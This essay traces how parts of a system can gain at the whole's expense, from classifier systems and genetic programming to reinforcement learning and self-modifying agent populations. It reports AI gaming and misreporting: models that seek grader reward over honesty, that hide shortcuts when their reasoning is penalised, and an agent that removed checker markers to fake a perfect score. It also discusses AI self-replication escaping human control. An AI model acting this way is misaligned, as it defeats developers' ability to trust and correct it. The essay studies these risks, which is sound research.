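A program that solves a problem in many steps may receive feedback only at the end, and must then assign credit to the steps that helped. In the 1970s and 1980s John Holland developed classifier systems, populations of simple if-then rules in which a rule passed some of its credit to the rules that had acted just before it. Credit could then move back from the final reward to the earliest useful step.

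*Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) argues that Holland's design could reward rules that contributed nothing. Many rules were active at once and usually shared any reward, so a rule could gain just by being active when the reward arrived, even if its action did harm.

Eric Baum described a stricter design in *Manifesto for an Evolutionary Economics of Intelligence* (1998). In the abstract, which the Emergent Epistemology Salon quoted in 2007, he argues that even rational agents will collaborate only if the system imposes a suitable structure. Baum called his system the Hayek machine, after the economist Friedrich Hayek.

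In Baum and Durdanovic's version, each rule is a small program with its own money. At every step, the rules bid for control of the whole task. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner, takes its action, and collects any reward from the task and the next winner's bid. Rich rules create mutated copies of themselves, and the system removes any rule whose money falls below its starting capital.

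Suppose rules A, B and C act in that order to solve a problem, and the reward is 10. They bid 2, 5 and 8, and A's payment leaves the system because no rule acted before it.

| Rule | Pays | Receives | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 from B | 3 |
| B | 5 to A | 8 from C | 3 |
| C | 8 to B | 10 from the task | 2 |

A and B profit although neither receives the reward directly. The gains add up to 8, which is the reward minus A's payment.

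Now add a rule, D, that does nothing useful. What it earns depends on how the system allocates control and rewards:

| Arrangement | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The highest bidder wins. D buys control from B for 8.5, does nothing and sells to C for 8 | 3 | 3.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Active rules share the reward. D pays B 1 to be active alongside C, and each receives 5 | 3 | 4 | −3 | 4 |
| The system picks the winner by lottery. D gets control from B for 2, does nothing and sells to C for 8 | 3 | −3 | 2 | 6 |

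Under Baum's rules, D pays more for control than it can earn back, so it eventually goes broke. If active rules share the reward, D profits and C, which finished the job, loses money. The lottery gives each rule a chance of winning in proportion to its bid, so D's bid of 2 beats C's bid of 8 one time in five. B then has to sell control for far less than it is worth. In the Hayek machine, B could have outbid D and kept control at no cost, because it would have been paying itself. Baum and Durdanovic call this protection a property right.

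The gains add up to 8 in every row, so a useless rule can profit even when money is conserved. But conserving money is still necessary. If a seller received 6 whenever a buyer paid 5, two rules could sell control to each other and each gain 1 every time it went back and forth, without making progress on the task.

Baum and Durdanovic argue that if money is conserved, everything has an owner, and rules make only profitable trades, then a new rule can earn money only by increasing the total reward from the task. Real rules will sometimes make bad trades, but those that keep doing so go broke. The argument concerns only the reward as the designer defined it, so a well-run economy will optimize for even a badly chosen reward.

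They tested the design on a puzzle in which a program has to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving one block at a time. The system learned to solve almost all random problems with stacks of 200 blocks, while the other methods they considered could handle stacks of eight at most. When they broke the conservation of money in various ways, the rules learned to exploit the error instead of solving the puzzle. When money drained out of the system too quickly, the economy collapsed, leaving essentially random rules.

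With the lottery, the system never solved problems of more than six blocks. This fits the argument about property rights, but the test does not isolate their effect. A lottery also gives control to poor rules more often, which would hurt performance even if no rule exploited another.

The design also excludes many programs that a person might write. If C had bid only 4, B would have lost 1 every time it did its job, so a chain of rules survives only if bids generally rise along it. An early version of the Hayek machine could solve large block problems only when it was also rewarded for partial progress. Baum (1999), in *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents*, reported that with those rewards it learned to solve problems of any size.

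Later researchers changed how classifier systems selected rules. In 1995 Stewart Wilson introduced a system that favoured rules that predicted their reward accurately, even if the reward was small. A rule that received large rewards in a few situations but failed in others no longer had an advantage over a reliable one.

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, revived Baum's auctions with agents that all use the same language model but have different instructions. On a set of mathematics problems, the agents did not reliably beat the model working alone, which scored 51.9 per cent. Their accuracy rose from 15.9 to 57.0 per cent in the best run, but the average across runs was 43.9 per cent. This version weakens Baum's property rights, because each agent's bid is fixed when it joins, so the agent cannot raise it to keep control.

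### Code that protects its carrier

Genetic programming, which John Koza popularized in the early 1990s, evolves whole programs. A computer scores each program on a task, and the better ones produce offspring by exchanging pieces of code. Over many generations the programs tend to become much longer without performing much better. Programmers call this bloat. Much of the extra code has no effect, such as an instruction that adds a number followed by one that subtracts it.

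One explanation is that useless code protects the useful code around it. Suppose a program has 20 working instructions, 90 per cent of its offspring undergo an exchange at one random point, and an exchange in working code ruins the program three times out of four. Without useless code, 1 − 0.9 × 0.75, or about 33 per cent, of the offspring still work. If the program also has 80 useless instructions, only one exchange in five hits working code, and 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.75, or about 87 per cent, still work. The longer program leaves more than twice as many working offspring, although both versions get the same score. Peter Nordin and Wolfgang Banzhaf worked out a formula of this kind in 1995.

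There are several rival explanations:

- William Langdon and Riccardo Poli pointed out in 1997 that far more long programs than short ones achieve any given score. A population that wanders at random among equally good programs will therefore tend towards longer ones.
- Terence Soule and James Foster argued in 1998 that removing code is usually harmless only if the piece is small enough to lie entirely within useless code. The piece that replaces it can be any size, so harmless exchanges add more code than they remove.
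- Stephen Dignum and Poli proposed in 2007 that exchanges create many very short programs, which score badly. Selection removes them, and the average length rises.

An experiment by Sean Luke in 2000 counts against protection as the main cause. When he stopped one type of useless code from spreading, the programs grew even faster. Luke concluded that such code was a result of growth, not its cause. Protection could still add to growth that began for another reason. The other explanations are compatible with one another.

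Even if the protection theory is right, useless code, unlike H59, is not a defector, because it leaves more copies only when the program carrying it leaves more working offspring. It harms the programmer instead, since the search slows down as programs fill with code that does nothing. Programmers usually respond by limiting program length or subtracting points for it.

### Groups of programs that reproduced

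Other researchers have tried to evolve cooperation deliberately. Matthew Moreno and Charles Ofria published a simulation in 2019 in which simple digital cells lived on a grid and collected a resource they needed to reproduce. Cells collected it faster if they coordinated in groups. A new cell could stay in its parent's group or start another.

Many populations evolved to reproduce as groups. Cells shared resources, saved some for new groups and left most of the reproduction to certain members. Some also evolved to destroy themselves if a mutation made them differ from the rest of their group, much as damaged cells do in an animal's body. A few populations evolved selfish behaviour instead.

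The cells in that study could adjust only the settings of strategies that Moreno and Ofria had written. In a later study the cells ran programs that evolved freely, and similar forms of sharing, self-destruction and divided reproduction appeared. Moreno and Ofria had designed the system to reward coordination and to let cells recognize members of their own group. The experiments show that programs can evolve restraint under favourable conditions, but not how often such conditions would arise without a designer.

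In 2014, Heather Goldsby, Ofria and colleagues examined one possible reason why some cells in a group specialize in reproduction. In their simulation, doing useful work damaged a cell's own code. Groups evolved in which some cells did most of the damaging work, while others kept their code in better condition and founded new groups.

As expected, relatedness also led to cooperation in experiments with small robots. Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, describes work by Markus Waibel, Dario Floreano and Laurent Keller in which teams of ten robots collected objects. One robot could push a small object, but large objects needed several. Unrelated robots evolved to collect small objects for themselves, while related robots evolved to move the large ones together, even though this lowered each robot's own score.

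### Separate scores for separate parts

In Eurisko and in classifier systems with shared rewards, each part had its own score, which it could raise without improving the whole. In Tierra, the score was the number of copies. *Evolutionary Connectionism* (Watson, Mills and colleagues, 2015) describes evolutionary transitions as changes that suppress differences in success among the parts. Moreno and Ofria's cell groups came closest to this, because a cell's descendants did best when its group did.

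The defectors also needed access to something that affected their success. H59 could edit the list of discoverers, and Tierra's parasites could run their neighbours' code. Lenat removed H59's access, while Baum let rules bid for control but made useless bids expensive. Removing only some access is risky, as in Tierra, where a ban on overwriting other programs did not stop parasites from running them.

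Defectors of this kind are hard to find from their scores, because a rule that has inflated its score looks the same as a very useful one. Lenat discovered what H59 was doing only by watching it run. A better test is to remove the part and see whether the whole does worse. This test would expose H59, and it would also work in systems that keep no separate score for each part, such as neural networks trained by gradient descent.

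## Whether training a neural network selects among its parts

Parts can evolve to defect only if they differ from one another, leave copies that resemble them, and can gain copies in a way that harms the whole. Eurisko's rules nearly met these conditions, since each rule had its own Worth rating and could raise it without helping the program. The weights of an ordinary neural network do not meet them, because training adjusts all the weights in place to improve one score. Reinforcement learning is more like selection, because the model tries out behaviours and training makes the successful ones more frequent. In several results from 2026, it spread traits that developers never asked for, although most of these traits probably helped the model earn reward.

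### One score for every weight

Developers usually express the outer objective as a loss, a measure of error that training is meant to reduce. Gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The amount it moves is the weight's effect on the loss multiplied by a step size the programmer chooses.

Suppose two groups of weights each add a number to a network's output, which should be 10. The first adds 8 and the second adds 6, so the output is 14 and the loss, the square of the error, is (14 − 10)², or 16. The loss rises at a rate of 8 as either number increases. If training can adjust the two numbers directly, one step with a step size of 0.05 lowers each by 0.4, and the output falls to 13.2. Further steps bring it to 10, with the groups adding 6 and 4.

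Now suppose the numbers are the sizes of two cell lineages in a tissue that needs ten cells. If the first grows by half in a round, from 8 to 12, and the second by a tenth, from 6 to 6.6, the total rises from 14 to 18.6, which is further from what the tissue needs. The first lineage outgrows the second because its cells divide whether or not the tissue needs them. A group of weights cannot divide, and training enlarges it only if that lowers the loss.

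Real networks have several layers, and a computation usually passes through several weights that multiply one another. Gradient descent changes a weight more when the weights it multiplies are large, so a strong computation grows faster than an equally useful weak one. In the simplest case, with two equal weights in series, the computation's strength grows at a rate proportional to its current value, as a population of dividing cells does. Once the strong computation has removed most of the error, little error remains to make the weak one grow.

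Computations in a network can compete, and a crude rule that develops early may keep a better one from developing. But a computation's growth depends on how much it lowers the loss. It can grow while raising the loss only by accident, for example when a training step is too large or a sample of examples is misleading.

A useless part might persist if the training signal does not reach it, as Elmore suggests. But many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If each step removes 0.01 per cent, a weight that contributes nothing falls to about 37 per cent of its original size after 10,000 steps. Weight decay does not protect against a part that lowers the loss in training but does harm elsewhere.

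### The Price equation without a population

The two-level Price equation separates selection within groups from selection between them, but the equation can also describe change in a single average. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses it to derive a formula that covers natural selection and most learning algorithms:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

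Here θ is a list of values, such as the average traits of a population or the weights of a network, and Δθ is the change in those values in one step. The other terms are:

- f, the force, which is usually the slope of performance with respect to each value. It is large where a small change would make a large difference.
- M, the metric, which determines how far the values move in response to a given force. In natural selection it consists of the variances and covariances of the traits. In plain gradient descent it is one fixed step size for all the weights.
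- b, the bias, which covers changes that do not come from the current slope. Some training algorithms have momentum, for example, and keep moving partly in the direction of their recent steps. In biology, mutations that tend to change offspring in one direction would count.
- ξ, the noise, which averages zero. In training it comes largely from estimating the slope on a small random sample of examples.

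Suppose that body length varies in a population with a variance of 4, and that each extra unit of length raises relative fitness by 0.1. If offspring resemble their parents, selection increases the average length by 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. The numbers in the network example also moved by 0.4, which was the step size of 0.05 multiplied by a slope of 8. The arithmetic is the same, but the variance of 4 comes from differences among individuals. If they were all identical, the variance would be zero and selection could not change the average. The programmer chooses the step size, and the network changes even though there is only one copy of it.

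Gradient descent also changes properties that are not part of the loss. A property changes at a rate proportional to the sum, over all weights, of each weight's effect on the property times its effect on performance. This sum takes the place of the covariance in the Price equation. If increasing one weight raises performance by 2 and answer length by 3, while increasing another raises performance by 1 and reduces answer length by 1, training lengthens the answers at a rate proportional to 2 × 3 − 1 × 1, or 5.

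Frank describes the formula as "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts", not as an empirical hypothesis. Because the two fields share this structure, researchers can transfer any result that depends only on these four terms from one to the other. The shared structure cannot show that a network contains competing parts, because the formula would hold even if there were none. *Design for an Individual*, a 2022 paper by Richard Watson, Michael Levin and Christopher Buckley, discusses a similar problem in biology. A researcher can treat any collection of organisms as a group and calculate how its traits vary with its success, but the result will not show which units are responsible for the change.

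Selection on wholes cannot explain how the first wholes arose, because there were none to select. Watson, Levin and Buckley propose that selection on the parts gradually changed the relations between them, such as which parts interact and depend on each other, much as learning changes the connections in a neural network. On this account, useful relations can develop without any signal about how well the whole is doing.

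They also suggest that a new individual needs relations in which success depends on the combination of its parts' roles. For example, two cells might do well together only if they take different roles, so knowing one cell's role doesn't help predict how the pair will do. A neural network needs an intermediate layer to learn a rule like this, which is why they compare evolutionary transitions to deep learning.

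This is still a hypothesis, and it describes almost the reverse of what developers do. Developers score the whole network from the first step of training, before its parts have learned anything, whereas bodies and colonies had to evolve features such as bottlenecks before selection could act on them effectively as units.

### How a behaviour becomes more frequent

In reinforcement learning, a language model typically writes several answers to the same question, a grader (often another program) scores each one, and training makes the answers that scored above average more likely. The model then produces more answers like those, which has a similar effect to the answers copying themselves.

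The best candidates for the parts are cognitive patterns, which *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* defines as computations within an AI that influence its actions. It predicts that training will favour a pattern to the extent that it leads to behaviour that gets the pattern selected, and that patterns that were more likely at the start have an advantage. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, argues that researchers may understand language models better by describing them in these terms.

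Patterns vary and can become more frequent, so two of the three conditions for defection are roughly in place. The third, benefiting from the work of others, is harder to meet. A defecting amoeba gains because its neighbours build the stalk, but answers to the same question usually receive separate scores and do not build on one another, so a pattern generally cannot gain reward from what other patterns do.

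Even so, the most rewarded pattern does not always spread fastest. Geodesic, a research group, analysed a simple model of this in 2026. Each strategy has a number attached to it, and the larger the number, the more often the AI uses the strategy. At each step of training, the number changes in proportion to

p × (r − r̄)

where p is the share of attempts that use the strategy, r is the strategy's reward, and r̄ is the average reward of all attempts.

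Suppose that strategies A and B always succeed and earn 1, while all other attempts fail and earn 0. At the start the AI uses A in 20 per cent of its attempts and B in 10 per cent, so the average reward is 0.3. The change for A is proportional to 0.2 × 0.7, or 0.14, and the change for B to 0.1 × 0.7, or 0.07. A gets twice the reinforcement because the AI tries it twice as often. If training continues in very small steps, the model gives these results:

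| Attempts that succeed | Using A | Using B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 10% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 35.5% | 14.5% | 2.4 |
| 90% | 75% | 15% | 5.0 |
| 99% | 92.5% | 6.5% | 14 |

In this model, A displaces B although the two strategies are equally good, because the more common strategy grows at a faster rate just by being more common. Under natural selection, two equally fit types that start at a ratio of 2 to 1 would stay at that ratio, apart from chance, because their members reproduce at the same rate.

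Chance matters too. If A and B start equally common and each training step uses only a few attempts, whichever happens to come up more often in the first steps tends to take over.

A common strategy can get more reinforcement at first than a rarer one with a higher reward. Geodesic considers an AI that can solve 80 per cent of its tasks honestly but can also cheat, which always works. Suppose it starts by trying honesty in 10 per cent of attempts and cheating in 2 per cent, and the rest earn nothing, so the average reward is 0.1. Each strategy's reinforcement is its frequency multiplied by how far its reward exceeds that average, which gives 0.1 × 0.7, or 0.07, for honesty and 0.02 × 0.9, or 0.018, for cheating. Once nearly all attempts are honest, the average reward is close to 0.8. Honesty then gets almost no further reinforcement, while cheating still earns 0.2 more than average, so with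 enough training cheating takes over.

Geodesic cautions that these results do not prove the same thing happens in language models. Strategies in a real network share weights, so they do not grow independently. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a related equation in which reinforcing one answer also changes the probability of others.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) provides some evidence that frequency and reward together predict how common a behaviour becomes. It estimated how common a behaviour was before reinforcement learning and how much more reward it earned than the alternatives, and the two figures together predicted its later frequency better than the starting frequency did alone. The starting frequencies come from earlier stages of training. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviours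 that a model learned in pretraining, when it learns to predict text.

### Traits that come along with reward

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, use the Price equation to track traits that the reward does not mention. They treat a model's possible answers as a population. If T is the average level of a trait across those answers, one step of training changes it by

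ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

Here s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the answer's probability after the step divided by its probability before. The second term accounts for any change in an answer's own trait score. It is zero for any trait visible in the text, because the same text always gets the same score.

Suppose half of a model's answers agree with a hint from the user, and a training step makes those answers 5 per cent more likely and the others 5 per cent less likely. The covariance is 0.025, so the share that agrees with the hint rises from 0.5 to 0.525.

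Soubki and colleagues tested this by training a small language model on arithmetic questions with four possible answers. In all but one set of runs, each question came with a hint suggesting an answer, and the hints were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. To measure how much the model deferred to the user, the researchers gave it 512 other questions with wrong hints and checked whether changing the hint changed the answer.

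Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Models trained with less accurate hints, or none, hardly ever followed wrong hints. The sum of the covariances matched the measured change to within 0.033 in every condition.

Following hints probably spread because it was useful during training, although it was not rewarded directly. If hints are right half of the time and the other three options are equally likely otherwise, a model that cannot do the arithmetic scores 50 per cent by following the hint and about 17 per cent by choosing any other option. If hints are right 25 per cent of the time, following them is no better than guessing.

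A trait can also spread without being useful. In a simulation with 512 questions and 16 possible actions for each, Soubki and colleagues made a trait more common among good actions but gave it no effect on reward. It spread along with those actions, as a useless gene spreads when it lies next to a useful one. In the simulation, each action either always had the trait or never did. But a language model might sometimes produce a good answer without the trait, and training could then separate the two, as sexual reproduction separates genes.

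The equation also worked for activity inside a network. Soubki and colleagues followed 15 internal features of a slightly larger model over 20 steps of training on mathematics problems. They froze the layers where they measured the features to keep the second term at zero. The correlation between estimated and measured changes was 0.98. But the estimates use the model's probabilities from before and after each step, so the equation can explain changes only after they have happened.

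### Learning to please the grader

A model can also learn to work out what its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model "reward-seeking" to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model behaves the same as a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so ordinary training cannot distinguish between them.

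To separate them, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed the model's beliefs by training two copies of it on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other it was the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The researchers ran this experiment on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training.

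| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader against users or developers. The results changed little when the researchers compared two authorities other than the grader, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone. In a separate test, an open model trained to cheat on its tests shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

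The result may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 were trained too differently for this comparison to show what makes reward-seeking grow.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

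Training on more environments can favour reasoning about the grader over tricks that each work in only one environment. As a rough example, suppose that training has 10,000 steps, divided evenly among the environments. The model tries each environment's trick in 5 per cent of attempts there, and reasons about the grader in 0.1 per cent of attempts everywhere. If both approaches beat the average reward by the same amount, the early reinforcement each receives is proportional to how often the model tries it multiplied by the number of steps in which it can help. With ten environments, each trick gets 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, and reasoning about the grader gets 0.001 × 10,000 = 10. With 100 environments, each trick gets only 5, while reasoning about the grader still gets 10.

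*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from another simple model. Even if a network rarely reasons about reward at first, enough variety in training can make that reasoning dominant.

Reward-seeking does not fit neatly into the division between inner and outer alignment. A model that pursues a high score as an end in itself has a goal close to the outer objective. The danger comes from the gap between that objective and what developers intended, and from what the model does when no grader is present. A model may also seek reward only to protect some other goal, and Højmark and colleagues' test does not distinguish the two cases.

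### Penalizing what a model admits

Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer shows an unwanted trait. This may fail if the penalty falls on a sign of the trait rather than the trait itself. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

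The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end. This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall in mentions.

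If the signs in the solutions fairly measure the number of shortcuts, there were 126 later for every 100 at the start. The model didn't mention about 11 of the first 100, compared with 46 of the later 126. The number it mentioned openly fell only from about 89 to 80, so its vocabulary changed much more than its behaviour.

Honeybee policing has the same weakness, since workers in anarchic colonies can lay eggs that other workers mistake for the queen's. In both cases, the control removes only the defectors or shortcuts that show the sign it detects, and any without that sign keep their advantage.

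Suppose an honest attempt gets an average reward of 0.6, a shortcut gets 0.9, and mentioning the shortcut reduces the reward by 0.5. Training then makes mentioned shortcuts rarer, because their reward of 0.4 is lower than that of an honest attempt. But a shortcut the model doesn't mention still gets 0.9, so training favours it over both. If the grader could detect shortcuts in the solutions and gave them no reward, hiding them would bring no benefit. Google cites this run as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

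### People as products of evolution

The comparison between human evolution and AI training has been central to a long dispute about how likely training is to produce the wrong goal, though the comparison does not concern defecting parts. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, defended its premise that people do not pursue genetic fitness in *Humans Aren't Fitness Maximizers* (2022).

Jacob Cannell disagreed in *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023). He judged evolution by its results, and by that standard humans, with a population of billions, are extremely successful. He argued that our species should have done poorly if human brains had been badly misaligned with genetic fitness.

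Critics reply that people's reproductive success so far does not show what they are aiming for. An agent that seeks red things will find the door in every maze where the door is red, but it can fail when the door is blue. Contraception is closer to the blue-door case, because it lets people have sex without having children, and many use it. Cannell and his critics can both be right, since his evidence concerns how many descendants people have left and theirs concerns what people choose when fitness and their other goals diverge.

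In *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), Quintin Pope disputed the comparison between evolution and AI training. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical point at which an AI's abilities suddenly spread to new areas but its good behaviour does not. Pope argued that natural selection shaped human values only indirectly, through the brain's learning rules and its sources of pleasure and pain, and that people then acquired their values from experience. He argued that AI training is more like learning within a lifetime, because it adjusts the network itself.

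According to Pope, a modern person who loves ice cream learned from different experiences than people on the savannah did, including eating ice cream, and so is not misapplying a goal learned there. He also attributed humanity's sudden rise to culture, which let each generation keep what earlier ones had learned, and argued that AI training has no similar loss of learning to overcome. Jan Kulveit objected that nobody understands the role of culture well enough to support that conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz objected that an AI might make a comparable leap another way.

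Pope's distinction weakens the case for using human evolution to predict how often training will fail. The problem remains, though, because learning within a lifetime can also produce goals that differ from what the brain's reward system evolved to promote. The hint experiment shows the same kind of failure in a network that learned directly from reward.

### Poor generalization or internal competition

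Elmore's comparison with meiotic drive concerns parts, unlike the one with human evolution. A driving gene biases its own transmission, so the AI counterpart would be a part of a network that affects how training changes that part. Some researchers conjecture that a capable model could influence its own training in this way.

Ordinary gradient descent offers little like the driver's opportunity, because a driver such as SD gains by excluding a rival chromosome, and a group of weights has no rival copy to exclude. Strategies in reinforcement learning do have rivals, because their shares of attempts must add up to 100 per cent. Like SD, strategy A in Geodesic's model gains on its rival, B, for a reason unrelated to merit. But A does not lower the reward, whereas SD reduces the number of offspring a male leaves.

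Suppression would also work differently in a neural network. A fruit fly population has to wait for a mutation that silences a driver, which may never arise. Gradient descent will usually begin to reduce the harm a part does at the next step, but only if that harm affects the training score and a small change to the weights would reduce it.

That last exception covers most of the cases described here. Models that follow wrong hints or break promises have learned something that probably worked in training and does harm elsewhere. This is poor generalization by the whole network and requires no conflict among its parts. Internal competition would mean that a part persists or spreads even though the network would score better in training without it.

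Researchers can also distinguish these two cases by removing the suspected part, the test that would expose H59 in Eurisko, and then measuring the training score. If the problem is poor generalization, the score should fall, because the part was helping the network earn reward. For example, a model that could no longer follow hints would lose reward wherever the hints were usually right and it could not do the arithmetic. If the part was gaining at the network's expense, the score should rise. It might not rise immediately, because the rest of the network may have adjusted to the part, just as fruit flies with drivers have come to depend on the genes that suppress them. Researchers would therefore have to train the network a little longer before comparing scores.

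## Populations of AI agents that copy and imitate one another

People and programs can copy a whole AI agent, whereas ordinary training does not copy the parts of a network. Agents can therefore evolve in the strict sense, and a few research systems already breed them. Agents can also imitate one another's behaviour without anyone copying them, and the best experiments on how cheating spreads are about this kind of imitation.

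### When agents evolve

An agent usually consists of a language model with fixed weights and a program around it that holds its instructions, tools and notes. A population of agents evolves by selection when something copies the agents, the copies inherit differences, and those differences affect how often each variant is copied. A company that runs 1,000 identical agents is copying them, but selection has no differences to act on. If the agents keep separate notes and the company wipes the notes every night, the agents differ but pass nothing on. They would start to evolve if the company instead began each day by giving them copies of the notes from the agents that had done best the day before.

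Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, turn these conditions into a checklist for developers. They would ask whether agents can start new instances, whether prompts, memories or code persist in those instances, whether anything rewrites that material, and whether rewards or markets favour some versions over others. They also ask whether agents have access to browsers, cloud computing and other outside resources. The checklist is meant to answer the question "Can this system become a lineage?", which a test of one model's abilities does not answer.

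### An archive of coding agents

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a population that meets all three conditions. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impractical, so the researchers tested each change instead. They started with one agent that could run commands and edit files, and then repeated three steps 80 times:

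1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours those with high test scores and those with few offspring so far.
2. The parent examines records of its own failures, proposes an improvement and makes the change in a copy of its code.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The language model stays the same as the agents evolve, so all the inherited differences are in the code around it. The share of problems solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on a second benchmark. With a newer language model, the original agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench problems and the best evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent, so the inherited code also helped with a model other than the one it evolved with.

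The agents could rewrite themselves but not the tests or the rule for choosing parents. In a later system, described in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), agents can also rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements, although people still wrote the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides the search by how productive an agent's whole line of descent is.

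Human selection does not guarantee the result people want. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, repeated self-modification could amplify misalignment. They saw a small example when they used the system to reduce how often the model falsely claimed to have used a tool. One agent, like Eurisko's rule H59, raised its score without doing the work. It got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking code relied on, although its instructions forbade this.

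### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes two ways AI might evolve. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment, as it did in Tierra. The paper describes the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards the ecosystem scenario.

They also doubt that breeding AI will stay as safe as breeding animals. Farmers have selected animals for traits, such as milk or fur, that do not affect farmers' control over breeding. But developers select AI for cognitive ability, and people can control other species because of their advantage in that ability.

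*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the researchers' institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, summarizes the rest of the case. A replicator can be dangerous without being intelligent, as the rabies virus shows by manipulating its hosts. AI could also evolve faster than organisms, because agents can pass on what they have learned and can design improvements instead of waiting for random mutations. If control over reproduction is imperfect, selection will favor most strongly the traits that escape it. The researchers therefore want central human control over the copying of AI systems to be "absolute and complete".

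Suppose each agent runs for one day and makes ten unauthorized copies, and a scanner deletes 95 per cent of them. Each agent leaves 0.5 surviving copies on average, so the population dies out. A variant whose copies escape the scanner 20 per cent of the time leaves two, so its numbers double every day. Imperfect control can therefore work, provided that no variant leaves more than one surviving copy on average. But nobody can check that for variants that do not exist yet, which is a reason to prevent unauthorized copying in the first place.

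### Domesticated or feral

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition among AI companies already amounts to Darwinian selection and would favour selfish systems. The philosophers Simon Friederich and Maarten Boudry replied in *The Selfish Machine* that AI is domesticated, because companies, regulators and customers select for obedience and helpfulness. They agreed with Hendrycks that AI could become a grave danger if it "went feral", meaning that it reproduced and competed without human supervision.

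Boudry extended this argument to the new paper, first in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) and then at greater length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. People set the tests in the Darwin Gödel Machine, and none of its agents reproduces on its own. Boudry also points out that decades of selecting chess programs for strength have not made them harder to control.

Müller and his co-authors had anticipated part of this reply. They wrote that the situation looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology" because anyone can download, alter and redistribute a model whose weights are public. Boudry answers that many breeders with different tastes are still breeders, as the history of dogs shows. On this view, a criminal who selects an AI for its skill at attacking computers is a malicious breeder, and the harm comes from human intentions rather than blind evolution.

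In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its behaviour, so testing may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or by exploiting security holes in other computers. This ability did not evolve, but it could allow evolution to begin outside human control. Because so much is at stake, they think regulators should act before the danger is certain.

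In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that dog breeders also judged animals only by what they could observe, and that precaution also does harm when it delays useful technology. He denies that current models deceive people for their own benefit, because deceiving people does not affect whether a deployed model is copied in the future. But he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the two sides agree on the most important rule and differ mainly over how urgent it is.

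Boudry is right that the Darwin Gödel Machine is a case of breeding. But people can do the selecting and still get an outcome that does not serve them, as the agent that removed the markers shows. The chess example is also weak, because a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent with command-line access can affect the systems meant to control it. A deployed model may gain nothing by deceiving a user, but developers decide which versions to keep partly based on test results. A version that misleads its testers could therefore be copied because it misled them, even with people in charge throughout.

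### Cheating by example

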